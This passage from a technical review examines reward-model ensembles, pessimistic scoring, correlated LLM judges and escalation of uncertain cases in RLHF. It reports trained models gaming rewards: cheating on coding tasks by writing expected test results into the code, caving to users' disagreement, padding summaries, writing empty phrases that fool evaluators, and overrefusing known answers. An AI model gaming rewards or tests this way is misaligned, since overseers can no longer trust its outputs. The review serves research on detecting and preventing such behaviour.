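The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, ensembles beat single reward models, and a pessimistic rule did not stop reward hacking in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They differ on whether adding a small penalty is enough. Eisenstein and colleagues saw the shift to lists at a KL weight of 0.05, five times the weight that worked for Coste and colleagues, although weights from experiments with different reward scales aren't strictly comparable.

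One cause is the source of the labels. In the gold design, a system that writes more lists has improved by definition if the gold model scores lists too highly. With human labels and a separate judge, the same change can count as reward hacking.

The artificial noise may also have favoured pessimism. Labels reversed at random have no pattern, so small models with different seeds will probably fit them differently, and their spread will reveal many of the resulting errors. Human labels also contain consistent tendencies. In the Reddit data, for instance, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and every ensemble member could learn to exaggerate that preference for length.

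The studies also differed in how long they trained, and a shorter run leaves less time for reward hacking to emerge. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each KL weight, roughly until the reward stopped rising. Coste and colleagues stopped at 3,000 steps and compared scores during training.

Ensemble diversity can't explain the gap between the two studies, because the one with the more pessimistic findings had the more varied ensembles. The labels, the models and the length of training all differed, so we can't tell from these studies how much each contributed.

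### Shared and private errors

A simple model accounts for much of this. Suppose member j's score for a response is

score = true quality + c + uⱼ

where c is an error common to all members and uⱼ is a private error that belongs to member j alone. If the errors are independent of one another, the mean of K members has the error variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/K

Averaging an ensemble's scores reduces only the error private to each member, not the error all members share. If each part has a variance of 1, one member's typical error is √2 ≈ 1.41, and the mean of five members has a typical error of √1.2 ≈ 1.10. Adding more members can't reduce the typical error below 1.

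The effect on best-of-n follows from the same numbers. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1, the errors are normal too, and the ensemble picks the best of 100 responses:

| Scorer | Typical error | True quality of the chosen response | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.41 | 1.45 | 2.90 |
| Mean of five | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.03 |
| Mean of unlimited members | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
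| Perfect scorer | 0 | 2.51 | 0 |

Five members give most of the benefit of averaging. The error shared by all members makes up half of the overestimate for a single member and 83% of it for the mean of five, so most of the remaining error is the kind that averaging can't remove.

The spread of an ensemble's scores doesn't reflect the error c that all members share, because adding c to every score shifts them all equally. With five members, the average variance between scores is 0.8 × Var(u), where u is each member's independent error. If Var(u) is 1 and Var(c) rises from 1 to 9, the typical error of the mean score rises from 1.10 to 3.03, but the spread stays the same.

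Pessimism can make matters worse in this model. If the private errors are normal and equally large on every response, the spread around the mean is unrelated to the error in the mean, so subtracting the spread only adds noise. The minimum is also less precise than the mean. With five members, its typical error is 1.20 after correcting for its constant downward shift.

A pessimistic rule helps when the errors that ensemble members don't share are much larger on some responses than on others. Suppose one member of five overrates a response by 10 points and the rest score it correctly. The mean is 2 points too high, but the standard deviation is 4, so subtracting half the standard deviation removes the error. If all five overrate the response by 2 points, the mean is off by the same amount, but the standard deviation is zero and the penalty has no effect.

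Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an ensemble's own scores, however they are used, cannot identify the error its members share. A set of scores averaging 3 could come from a response worth 3 that the members rated correctly, or from a response worth 1 that they all overrated by 2. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human answers, or an assumption about the errors.

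The outside evidence also contains errors. If a developer compares the members with one human answer per response, that reviewer's deviation from the average reviewer enters every member's apparent error and can't be distinguished from an error the members share. When the shared error c has a variance of 1 and individual answers also vary with a variance of 1, the shared error appears to have a variance of 2. Afrin and Shihab show that two independent measurements fix this. The developer calculates each member's error against one reviewer and then against another, and takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. Because the two reviewers' deviations are independent, they add nothing to the covariance on average.

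They also compared aggregation rules on 120 school mathematics questions, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers. The mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%, one question more. The best single model did so for 7.5%. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this is a weak test of the differences between rules.

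*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the more favourable side of the argument. It proves that if a reward model stays close to the true reward on the starting model's responses, most of the gain from training on it carries over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly averaging an ensemble helps when its members are drawn from a distribution of training runs. As members are added, the average approaches the mean of all possible runs, which removes variation between runs but keeps any bias that the training procedure produces every time.

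In a two-step score, the errors common to all ensemble members would include those from a shared language model, shared training ratings and unclear questions. The common errors would also include every error in the scoring function f if all members' answers pass through it.

### Correlated errors among language-model judges

A developer can try to reduce the common part by combining language models from different companies. Several groups measured in 2026 how independent such judges are. They recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the average correlation ρ between pairs of judges' errors. For K judges with equally variable errors, the mean error is as variable as that of

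K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the model above, ρ is 0.5, so five members are worth 1.67 independent ones and no number of members is worth more than 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of chatbot responses in which the better one was known. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product information for online shops.

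| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

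Agreement among these judges is weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among independent judges would be. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 items. Standard methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. By the same calculation, human annotators' votes on those items were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes, so people's errors overlap too, but less.

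Errors in the reference labels could inflate such correlations, for the reason Afrin and Shihab give. The effect seems small here, since the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226 when Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their labels.

Changing the random seed helps very little. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two judges that differed only in their seed, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second seed added the equivalent of 0.11 of a judge. Using a different model family helps more. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. For frontier models, though, changing the provider made almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

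A panel of highly correlated judges can still be accurate. The three frontier judges from different companies were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs. Adding weaker but more independent judges made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs. On a second dataset, about safety, frontier judges were less accurate and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3%. Kohli's panel was no better than its best member, while the *SynthAVE* panel beat all of its members. The correlation measures how much voting can improve on the individual judges, which matters less when the judges are already good.

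All these figures describe errors on ordinary test items. A system in training searches for outputs that the whole panel overrates, so the panel members' errors should overlap more on those outputs than on ordinary test items.

### Later tests in reinforcement learning

Tests from 2026 on larger language models show the same partial protection that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, included the average of several reward models as a baseline for their own method. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, how long its summaries became, and how often it cheated on coding tasks, for example by writing the expected test results into the program. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

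| | Before training | Ordinary training | With a KL penalty | With averaged reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in to the user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Average length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 |
| Cheated on coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% |

Averaging reduced the increase in giving in to users by about half, the increase in length by 61% and the increase in cheating by 31%. A plain KL penalty did nearly as well on two of the three. But the helpfulness score in the first experiment was lower with averaging (66.9) than with ordinary training (79.2). The experiments did not include a pessimistic rule.

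In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) used a design close to that of Coste and colleagues to compare the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty over four reward models with a single merged model, which starts as several specialised copies and ends as their weighted average. Most versions of the merged model led to higher gold scores than all three ensemble rules. However, the merged model's gold score still peaked and then declined, and averaging the copies' weights cannot remove a bias that all the copies share.

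#### Several evaluators and one question

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) comes closest to testing the two-step design. Evaluator models read a response and answer general questions about it, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is a weighted sum of the log probabilities they give to the desired answers. People set the weights, whereas a two-step design would learn them.

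A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics problems while acting as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% without any use of the true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write empty phrases asserting that its conclusion was the only logical one, or to repeat its final answer many times, and the evaluator answered "yes" to wrong solutions.

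Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed at the same late stage. The system had learned patterns that most of the evaluators scored highly.

Averaging logarithms is already somewhat pessimistic. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.29. A single firm objection should therefore have greatly reduced the system's reward. The collapse suggests that there were too few such objections, as the shared-error model would predict.

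Giving the evaluator a small number of true answers worked better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the true answer for 10% of the training prompts, and slipped only slightly with 1%. A trick that fools an evaluator without the answers tends to fail on those prompts, which the system cannot identify. Questions about safety or clarity have no answer key. For these, a developer could instead collect new reviewers' answers for a small share of outputs, but this experiment does not show how well that would work.

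#### When the shared error is a low score

Members of an ensemble can also underrate the same good outputs, and pessimism then makes the damage worse. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A language-model judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct and accepted answers above a threshold. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

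At the judge's default threshold, models learned to answer nearly every question, including those they got wrong. The researchers therefore made the judge stricter until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. For one judge, this meant rejecting any answer with a probability below about 0.98. That judge gave slightly lower probabilities to answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia, and it rejected 11 of the 12 correct ones in the training data. After training with the stricter threshold, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. After training with the default threshold, it refused none.

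Using several judges did not help. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers, and the two models trained on it refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. When one of four of these judges wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Models trained instead on an answer key with enough random rejections to cause the same number of refusals overall refused 19% and 50% of these capitals.

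Errors without a pattern did much less harm on new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary code computed from the question and the answer. After the model was trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of its wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorised individual mistakes and had no rule to apply to new questions. Averaging removes errors like these most easily, and they seem to matter least on new prompts.

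### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

A measure of unfamiliarity does not depend on disagreement between members, so it can rise on an output that every member would overrate. The penalty that Yu and colleagues call caution works this way, using a small network's error in copying the reward model's features. They trained that network on Llama-3.2-3B's answers to problems from the training part of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They then used the penalty to choose among up to 512 new answers to each question on three benchmarks. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy at 512 answers:

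| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The combination beat the reward model on all three. On GSM8K, most of its lead came from avoiding the drop in accuracy that the reward model alone suffered as the number of answers grew. The reward model alone reached 79.3% with fewer answers, so a developer who knew to stop there would have scored only about two points below the combination.

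Selecting by the penalty alone, shown in the last column, means choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score. This did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks, where adding the reward model's score made the choice worse. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model fails on problems much harder than those it was trained on, and favours answers that only look careful.

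The penalty therefore acted as a scoring rule in its own right, and on these benchmarks it worked better than the reward model. Part of its advantage may come from format. For one question, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was a long, wrong solution that left out the required final line. Adding the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, the combined score favored a short, correct answer in the right format, which the reward model alone had ranked 976th. The penalty favors typical answers, which works well on questions with one checkable answer because typical answers to them are often correct. It would be less useful where reviewers value an original response, or where the typical response has a flaw they dislike.

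The combination also failed to prevent reward hacking on BigBench-Hard, where its accuracy fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%. In a separate test on GSM8K, final accuracy rose with the penalty's weight, from 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the total weight to 76.0% at 40% and 81.0% at 80%. A developer without correct answers to check against could easily have chosen a weight that gave little protection.

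Copying the reward model's features more accurately did not improve the penalty. The larger networks had about half the copying error of the smaller ones, but their final accuracy was 78.4–80.2%, compared with 81.3–82.2% for the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can become so good at copying that its error is low even on unusual answers, and so no longer identifies them.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty only in best-of-n, not in reinforcement learning. AdvPO's measure, which also comes from a single reward model, rose with the proxy's error during reinforcement learning on two tasks. The interval widths that Pan and colleagues propose have not been tested this way. A system trained against any of these measures could learn to produce overrated responses that look familiar.

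## Penalising contested answers, or passing them to people

Pessimistic scoring guards against mistakes in the score. It doesn't justify penalising a response when reviewers' ratings are predicted perfectly and the reviewers disagree. A perfect predictor gives responses A and B the same mean of 3. Scoring B lower because its ratings are split between 1 and 5 is a choice about how much weight to give objections, and improving the predictor doesn't settle that choice.

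### Reasons to lower the score

The main argument for penalising contested answers is that disagreement can be a sign of harm. Reviewers who call a response dangerous may have noticed something that the others missed, or they may belong to the group it would hurt. A mean lets eight satisfied reviewers outweigh two who object, and a majority vote removes the two objections from the data. A penalty for disagreement gives the two reviewers some protection. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied the line between hateful and merely offensive posts, and its results suggest that majority labels make models overconfident on the posts that divide annotators. The paper covers one dataset and one family of models, and only hypothesises that the finding extends to reward models.

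Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, argue on statistical grounds that a cautious system should avoid contested responses, because their quality is harder to verify. The average of n ratings has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. With four ratings each, a response like B (σ = 2) has a standard error of 1 point, and a response with σ = 0.5 has a standard error of 0.25. B would need 64 ratings to match that.

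Their method applies the entropic rule to reviewers' ratings instead of to the members of an ensemble. The version that did best takes every candidate whose entropic score is within a small margin of the highest, then picks the one with the least disagreement, so avoiding disagreement lowers the entropic score by at most that margin. In a test on MT-Bench prompts, one group of people supplied ratings for selection and another judged the results. Compared with choosing the highest mean, the method raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and cut the standard deviation between raters from 0.67 to 0.55. On the most contested fifth of prompts, the average rose from 7.62 to 8.34. On the least contested fifth, 80 of 100 comparisons were ties.

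The penalty must have raised the average by avoiding errors in the selection scores, because if those scores had been exact, no rule could have achieved a higher average than choosing the highest mean. This supports the statistical argument, but not a penalty on disagreement that the predictor already captures. In automated tests, where reward models replaced the human raters, the method lowered the mean reward slightly, by 0.07 to 0.14 points.

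### The jailbreak experiment

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a cautious rule would make a reward model less likely to favour jailbroken responses. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which annotators were told to pick the more helpful reply in one half and the less harmful reply in the other. Because the prompts revealed which instruction applied, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then trained reward models on the mixture without indicating which instruction each label followed.

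The test set had 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. The cautious rule scored each response by the 1% quantile of its predicted distribution. For a normal distribution, that is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

| Reward model | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
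| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten categories, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten categories, scored by the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The quantile rule more than halved the failures of the ten-category model without lowering its accuracy, although that model was already two points less accurate than the single-score model. The researchers tested only which response each reward model scored higher and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

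The disagreement in this experiment came from two different instructions, not from people answering the same question differently. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the jailbroken response just 3.7% of the time, though it was useless for judging helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues write that, ideally, separate models would be trained for the two aims and combined explicitly, which requires knowing the instruction behind each label. A two-step score has that information because it measures helpfulness and harm separately. The scoring function can then weight harm heavily without penalising disagreement.

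*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) similarly penalises variation between up to 17 reward signals for one response, so that a high score for correctness cannot fully make up for a failure on safety. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, its largest model scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for a method without the penalty. This is evidence for caution when a response does badly on one question, which can happen even if every reviewer agrees.

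The form of the penalty also matters when a model learns its variances from comparisons alone, because, as Fang and colleagues showed, such data do not determine the scale of the scores. Suppose one response has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 1.2 and no variance. Subtracting half the variance gives 1.5 and 1.2, so the first response wins. Doubling the scale doubles the means but quadruples the variance, so the penalised scores become 2 and 2.4 and the second response wins. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem because changing the scale multiplies the standard deviation and the mean by the same factor.

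### Reasons not to lower it

A penalty on disagreement favours bland answers. Reviewers' scores vary little for a response that nobody loves or hates, so it can beat one that most reviewers prefer. Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree about chatbot responses and concluded that most of the disagreement came from individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. If some people like long answers and others like short ones, the penalty lowers the scores of both.

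Penalising contested answers can also give a small group too much power. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences when a developer pools comparisons. Scoring by a low quantile makes this easier. Under the 1% rule, two reviewers in a hundred could reduce any response's score to the minimum by giving it the lowest rating.

Some ratings may be weak evidence of harm or taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often don't express a real preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers. If people have no settled view on a question, their ratings will vary even when nothing is wrong with the response.

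A milder option is to learn less from contested ratings. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that makes smaller training updates when annotators' feedback varies widely. This gives the system less encouragement to produce a contested response, without training it to avoid one. But according to the paper, any method with a single score still risks oversimplifying real differences of opinion.

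### Four contested responses

The invented ratings below show what a penalty of one standard deviation does in four kinds of dispute. Each set of ten represents all reviewers, so there is no uncertainty about how they would answer.

| Dispute | Response | Ratings | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Direct | Six 5s, four 2s | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Style | Bland compromise | Ten 3s | 3.0 | 3.0 |
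| Safety | Advice that two call dangerous | Eight 5s, two 1s | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Safety | More careful advice | Ten 4s | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Fact | Correct | Three 5s, seven 2s | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Fact | Popular but false | Seven 5s, three 2s | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Fact | Evasive | Ten 3s | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Politics | Takes the majority's side | Eight 5s, two 1s | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Politics | Sets out both sides | Ten 3s | 3.0 | 3.0 |

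The penalty changes the winner in all four disputes. The style example is based on a hypothetical case in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), where 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The mean gives everyone the direct style. With the penalty, six reviewers lose two points each, four gain one point each, and nobody gets the style they wanted. Asking users which style they prefer would serve both groups better than either rule.

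The penalty works best in the safety dispute, where it gives up 0.2 points of average rating to avoid advice that might hurt someone. With a real panel of ten, though, the two objections could be mistakes. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of marking a safe response as dangerous by mistake, at least two out of ten will do so about 9% of the time. At a 10% chance, it happens 26% of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* has the same problem with its panels of three, where a 2–1 split may only mean that one annotator misread the post. A person who reads the reasons for the objections can often tell whether they are mistakes. If the advice is about mixing medicines and the two objectors are pharmacists, they are probably right.

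For the factual question, the mean selects the false answer and the penalty selects the evasive one. An evasive answer may be better than a false one, but the correct answer comes last under both rules. If 95% of reviewers believed the false answer and the rest gave it a 2, the false answer would still score 4.2 after the penalty and win again. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related bias and shows that when raters favour responses that agree with the user's stance, the learned reward does too. No way of combining the ratings will reliably fix errors like these. The developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a trusted source or a specialist.

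In the political dispute, the penalty favours the response that sets out both sides, which many developers would want from a chatbot that serves everyone. But it would also let a minority block a well-supported statement that has become politically contested. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes other options, including showing the user several answers, writing a statement that people on different sides can accept, and matching the system to the user's stated preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method designed for diverse opinions can still lose that diversity if it finally selects just one of several acceptable answers.

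The contested safety advice and the partisan answer have identical ratings, so any rule that uses only the ratings must treat them the same. The right treatment depends on which question divided the reviewers. A two-step score can account for this because its scoring function receives the answers to each question separately. For example, the function could lower the score sharply once more than 10% of reviewers call a response unsafe, and use the plain mean for style.

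### Discounting for both kinds of uncertainty

A proposal from April 2026 lowers the score for predictor uncertainty and reviewer disagreement together. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives each action the score

μ / (1 + λ(α × ensemble spread + β × annotator spread))

where μ is the ensemble's average estimate of the action's long-term value, and both spreads are standard deviations. In the experiments λ was 2 and α and β were both 0.5, so the rule divided μ by one plus the sum of the two spreads. An action worth 10 with spreads of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 5.

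Division rewards uncertainty when values are negative. An action worth −10 with the same spreads would score −5, which is higher than if it were certain. The ranking also depends on where zero lies. An action worth 4 with a total spread of 1 scores 2, which is less than a certain 3. Subtracting 5 from both values changes the scores to −0.5 and −2, which reverses the order. Bradley-Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero, so a developer would have to choose one before using this rule on them.

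Singha tested the rule on small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, not on language models. In the grid worlds, an agent had to reach a goal worth 10 points, but each trap square added 4 points to the reward the agent saw, even though the true objective penalised traps. Three simulated annotators rated the agent's actions, and one gave much noisier ratings on trap squares than elsewhere. The design therefore made the annotators disagree more on trap squares, which real annotators may not do.

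On the largest grid, the agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard learning method. Its observed reward averaged 1.2 points per episode, compared with 166 for the standard method. Most of the lost reward came from traps, as Singha intended. But an agent that made 274 trap visits and reached the goal every time would have averaged at least 13 points, even if it used all 80 permitted steps and lost 0.1 points for each. The agent therefore seems to have seldom reached the goal, so the discount may have reduced its legitimate reward as well.

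In a separate comparison, the standard method averaged 16.2 trap visits. Discounting by annotator spread alone reduced the average to 9, discounting by ensemble spread alone reduced it to 4, and using both reduced it to about zero. Training with the ensemble took two to three times as much compute. Singha also found that a λ above 10 could make the agent too cautious to explore.

### Abstaining from uncertain judgements

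A system can decline to score a doubtful answer rather than give it a lower score. With the diffusion reward model described earlier, rejecting the least certain comparisons improved accuracy much more than subtracting a penalty did. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose when a language-model judge should abstain. The judge sees a few examples of one annotator's choices and predicts how that annotator would compare two new responses. It repeats this for several annotators, and its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning response.

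The developer then sets the minimum confidence using cases that people have already labelled. The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with the human majority. It stops before the bound exceeds the chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the judge answers 200 cases at some threshold. If it disagrees with the majority on 12 of them, the upper bound is about 9% and the threshold is acceptable. With 15 disagreements, the bound is about 10.5% and the threshold is too low.

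A cheap model can judge cases first and pass those it is uncertain about to a more expensive one. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement, a chain of three models judged 55.7% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the chain judged 79.1% of cases with more than 80% agreement, and the two cheaper models judged 88% of those cases.

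Jung and colleagues found that the judges tended to abstain on cases that people also considered subjective. The method would therefore pass many disputes about style to a person, who might have no better answer. The target is agreement with the majority of reviewers, so a confident judge can meet it while repeating a factual mistake that most of them make.

### Asking a stronger judge

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, so a system that abstains during training has to drop the case or get a judgement from elsewhere. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it answers. Their reward model takes two responses together and predicts the difference in reward. It also measures how far the pair lies from its training data, and sends the pair to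 DeepSeek-R1 if that distance is above a threshold.

The researchers deliberately ignore uncertainty that comes from human disagreement. If people are divided, a stronger judge can only pick a side or declare a tie. But if the reward model lacks relevant training data, a judge with broader knowledge may give a better answer.

They compared this method with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs:

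| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench accuracy | Time | RM-Bench accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 107 s | 68.0% | 518 s |
| Most uncertain 9.2% and 10.7% | 89.2% | 245 s | 71.6% | 1,113 s |
| Most uncertain 42.5% and 44.1% | 91.6% | 609 s | 81.9% | 3,007 s |
| Random 42.5% and 44.1% | 89.1% | 541 s | 77.1% | 2,615 s |
| All | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Where a row gives two shares, the first is for RewardBench and the second is for RM-Bench, a harder test in which style can mislead the reward model. The judge took longer on each uncertain pair than on a random one. Even so, sending it the most uncertain 9.2% of RewardBench pairs gave about the same accuracy as sending it a random 42.5%, in less than half the time.

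The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues trained language models with the method. Sending 18.3% of comparisons to the judge raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending a similar number of comparisons chosen at random raised it to 28.5%.

Xu and colleagues suggest also sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators and adding the annotators' answers to the training data. People could review only a small part of what the judge handled. The judge received 21,363 comparisons in that training run, which would take one person about 356 hours at a minute each.

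### Errors that uncertainty does not reveal

A system that uses ensemble spread to decide which cases to send to a judge or a person will miss those where all the predictors make the same mistake. A shared error does not widen the spread, so the system keeps its own score and nobody checks it.

If a developer had used Kohli's panel of nine language-model judges and sent every split decision to people, they would have sent 681 of the 1,000 items. Even if people then answered all of those correctly, about 29 errors would remain where all nine judges had agreed on the wrong answer.

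The measure Xu and colleagues use, like other measures of unfamiliarity, can detect some errors that an ensemble would miss, but not errors caused by a bias learned from the training data. A stronger judge with the same bias would not correct those errors even if it received the cases.

Training can make this worse. A response that every predictor wrongly scores highly avoids review, so reinforcement learning favours it over one that a person might mark down. The share of cases sent for review could then fall while the number of errors rises. To detect this, a developer can also send people a random sample of the cases on which the predictors are confident. A random sample of 100 of Kohli's unanimous items would contain about nine errors.
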